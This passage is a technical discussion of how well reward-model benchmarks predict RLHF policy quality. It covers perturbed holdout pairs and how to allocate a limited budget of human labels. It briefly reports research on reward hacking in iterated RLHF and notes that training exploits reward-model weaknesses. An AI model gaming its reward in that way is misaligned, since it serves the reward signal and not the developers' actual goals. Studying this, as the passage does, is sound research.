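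Human judgements of trained policies are rare because they are expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to label training data for the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then trained one policy per reward model by direct preference optimisation. They collected 12,190 blind votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. This is the fifth level of test, human judgement of the policy. Users rated four of the nine policies slightly below the original Llama model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

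Accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human preference pairs was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.77, but the study included only nine reward models, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the users' ratings. The researchers compared many measures and subject areas, so the best predictor may have come out on top partly by luck, as the best of twenty reward models can.

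They also found that a reward model's score in its weakest categories predicted the trained policy's performance slightly better than its average score did, perhaps because training exploits any weakness. A small holdout has too few pairs per category to apply this finding. If fifty pairs fall into five categories of ten, a reward model that is 80% accurate in every category will, by chance, score about 65% on average in its lowest one.

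*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tests whether reward models can identify which response suits a particular user. Each of its 2,830 questions has one response that meets the user's known requirements and another that does not meet them but is otherwise good. The best reward model scored 75.94% in its best category. Reward model rankings on this benchmark predicted policy performance better than rankings on two earlier personalised datasets, but the correlations were low.

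| Study | Reward models | Best-of-n | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 0.75 | 0.61 (PPO) |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | 0.87 | Little relation above a low threshold (PPO) |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Not tested on policies | 0.77 (direct preference optimisation) |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 0.26 | 0.37 (PPO) |

Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor, and support the rankings with narrow error bars for each reward model's accuracy. Those error bars reflect the number of questions, but the correlation was calculated from only six reward models. With six, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The policy also had only half a billion parameters.

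### Whether perturbed pairs predict better

A policy's responses vary in wording, so a reward model's accuracy on reworded pairs could plausibly predict the policy's quality better than its accuracy on the original pairs. The evidence is limited and mixed.

Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase a growing share of the test prompts and left the prompts for evaluating the policy unchanged. Accuracy still predicted success about as well for best-of-n, but for PPO the correlation weakened steadily as the share of paraphrases grew. They also instructed GPT-4o to turn safety-related prompts into new, safe ones, which complicates the result because some of these "paraphrases" probably changed the question.

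In contrast, the consistency-trained reward model from Wu and colleagues selected better responses despite its lower accuracy on original pairs. But this compares only two reward models, which is too few to establish a general pattern.

Reward Auditor's downstream experiment seems closest to an answer, but it measured only how much worse a policy gets when training is perturbed. A poor reward model could score well on this measure if it produced equally bad policies with and without perturbation. Zang and colleagues also used the same chat dataset for the audit and the training, and they didn't test whether ordinary accuracy would have predicted the result equally well.

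A decisive experiment would evaluate at least twenty reward models on original pairs, reworded pairs and an equal number of new pairs, then train a policy with each model and ask people to judge the responses. Until someone runs this experiment, a perturbed holdout is best treated as a separate test of robustness.

### Spending a labelling budget

Suppose a developer can pay for 150 human judgements. The table compares three ways to use them on a reward model with 80% accuracy, assuming ρ = 0.8 for rewordings and ρ = 0.3 for different comparisons under the same prompt.

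| Use of 150 judgements | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 pairs, plus two checked rewordings of each | 58 | 5.3 points |
| 50 prompts with three responses each, all compared | 94 | 4.1 points |
| 150 prompts with one pair each | 150 | 3.3 points |

New prompts give the most precise estimate of accuracy. For predicting a policy, more responses per prompt have an additional advantage, because best-of-n ranks many responses to the same prompt. Wen and colleagues found that, with a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt were generally better than more prompts. When they instead fixed the number of noisy pairwise judgements, extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, though the benefit soon shrank, and did not help significantly for PPO. These simulations used far more than fifty prompts, and very small sets may benefit more from more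 varied prompts.

Costs can change the choice. A standard result from survey design gives the best number of rows per source item as

m = √( (cost of a new item / cost of an extra row) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

If a lawyer needs an hour to read a contract and ten minutes to compare two summaries of it, three or four comparisons per contract are best when ρ = 0.3. For everyday chat, where finding another prompt takes almost no time, one comparison per prompt is best.

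The same formula applies to unchecked rewordings. If a human label costs 70 cents, a machine-made rewording costs one cent and ρ is 0.8, it is best to use about four wordings per pair. With a budget of $35, using four wordings lowers the standard error from 5.7 points to 5.4, provided the original label is still correct for every rewording.

Labels also become less useful as the policy changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected simulated preferences on the latest policy's responses, retrained the reward model and trained the policy again. Reward hacking decreased from round to round, especially when they kept the old labels alongside the new ones, and most of the gains came in the first three rounds. The experiment concerned training data, but the responses in a holdout also become less like the current policy's as training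 continues. A developer who plans several rounds of training should therefore save part of the labelling budget for later policies' responses.
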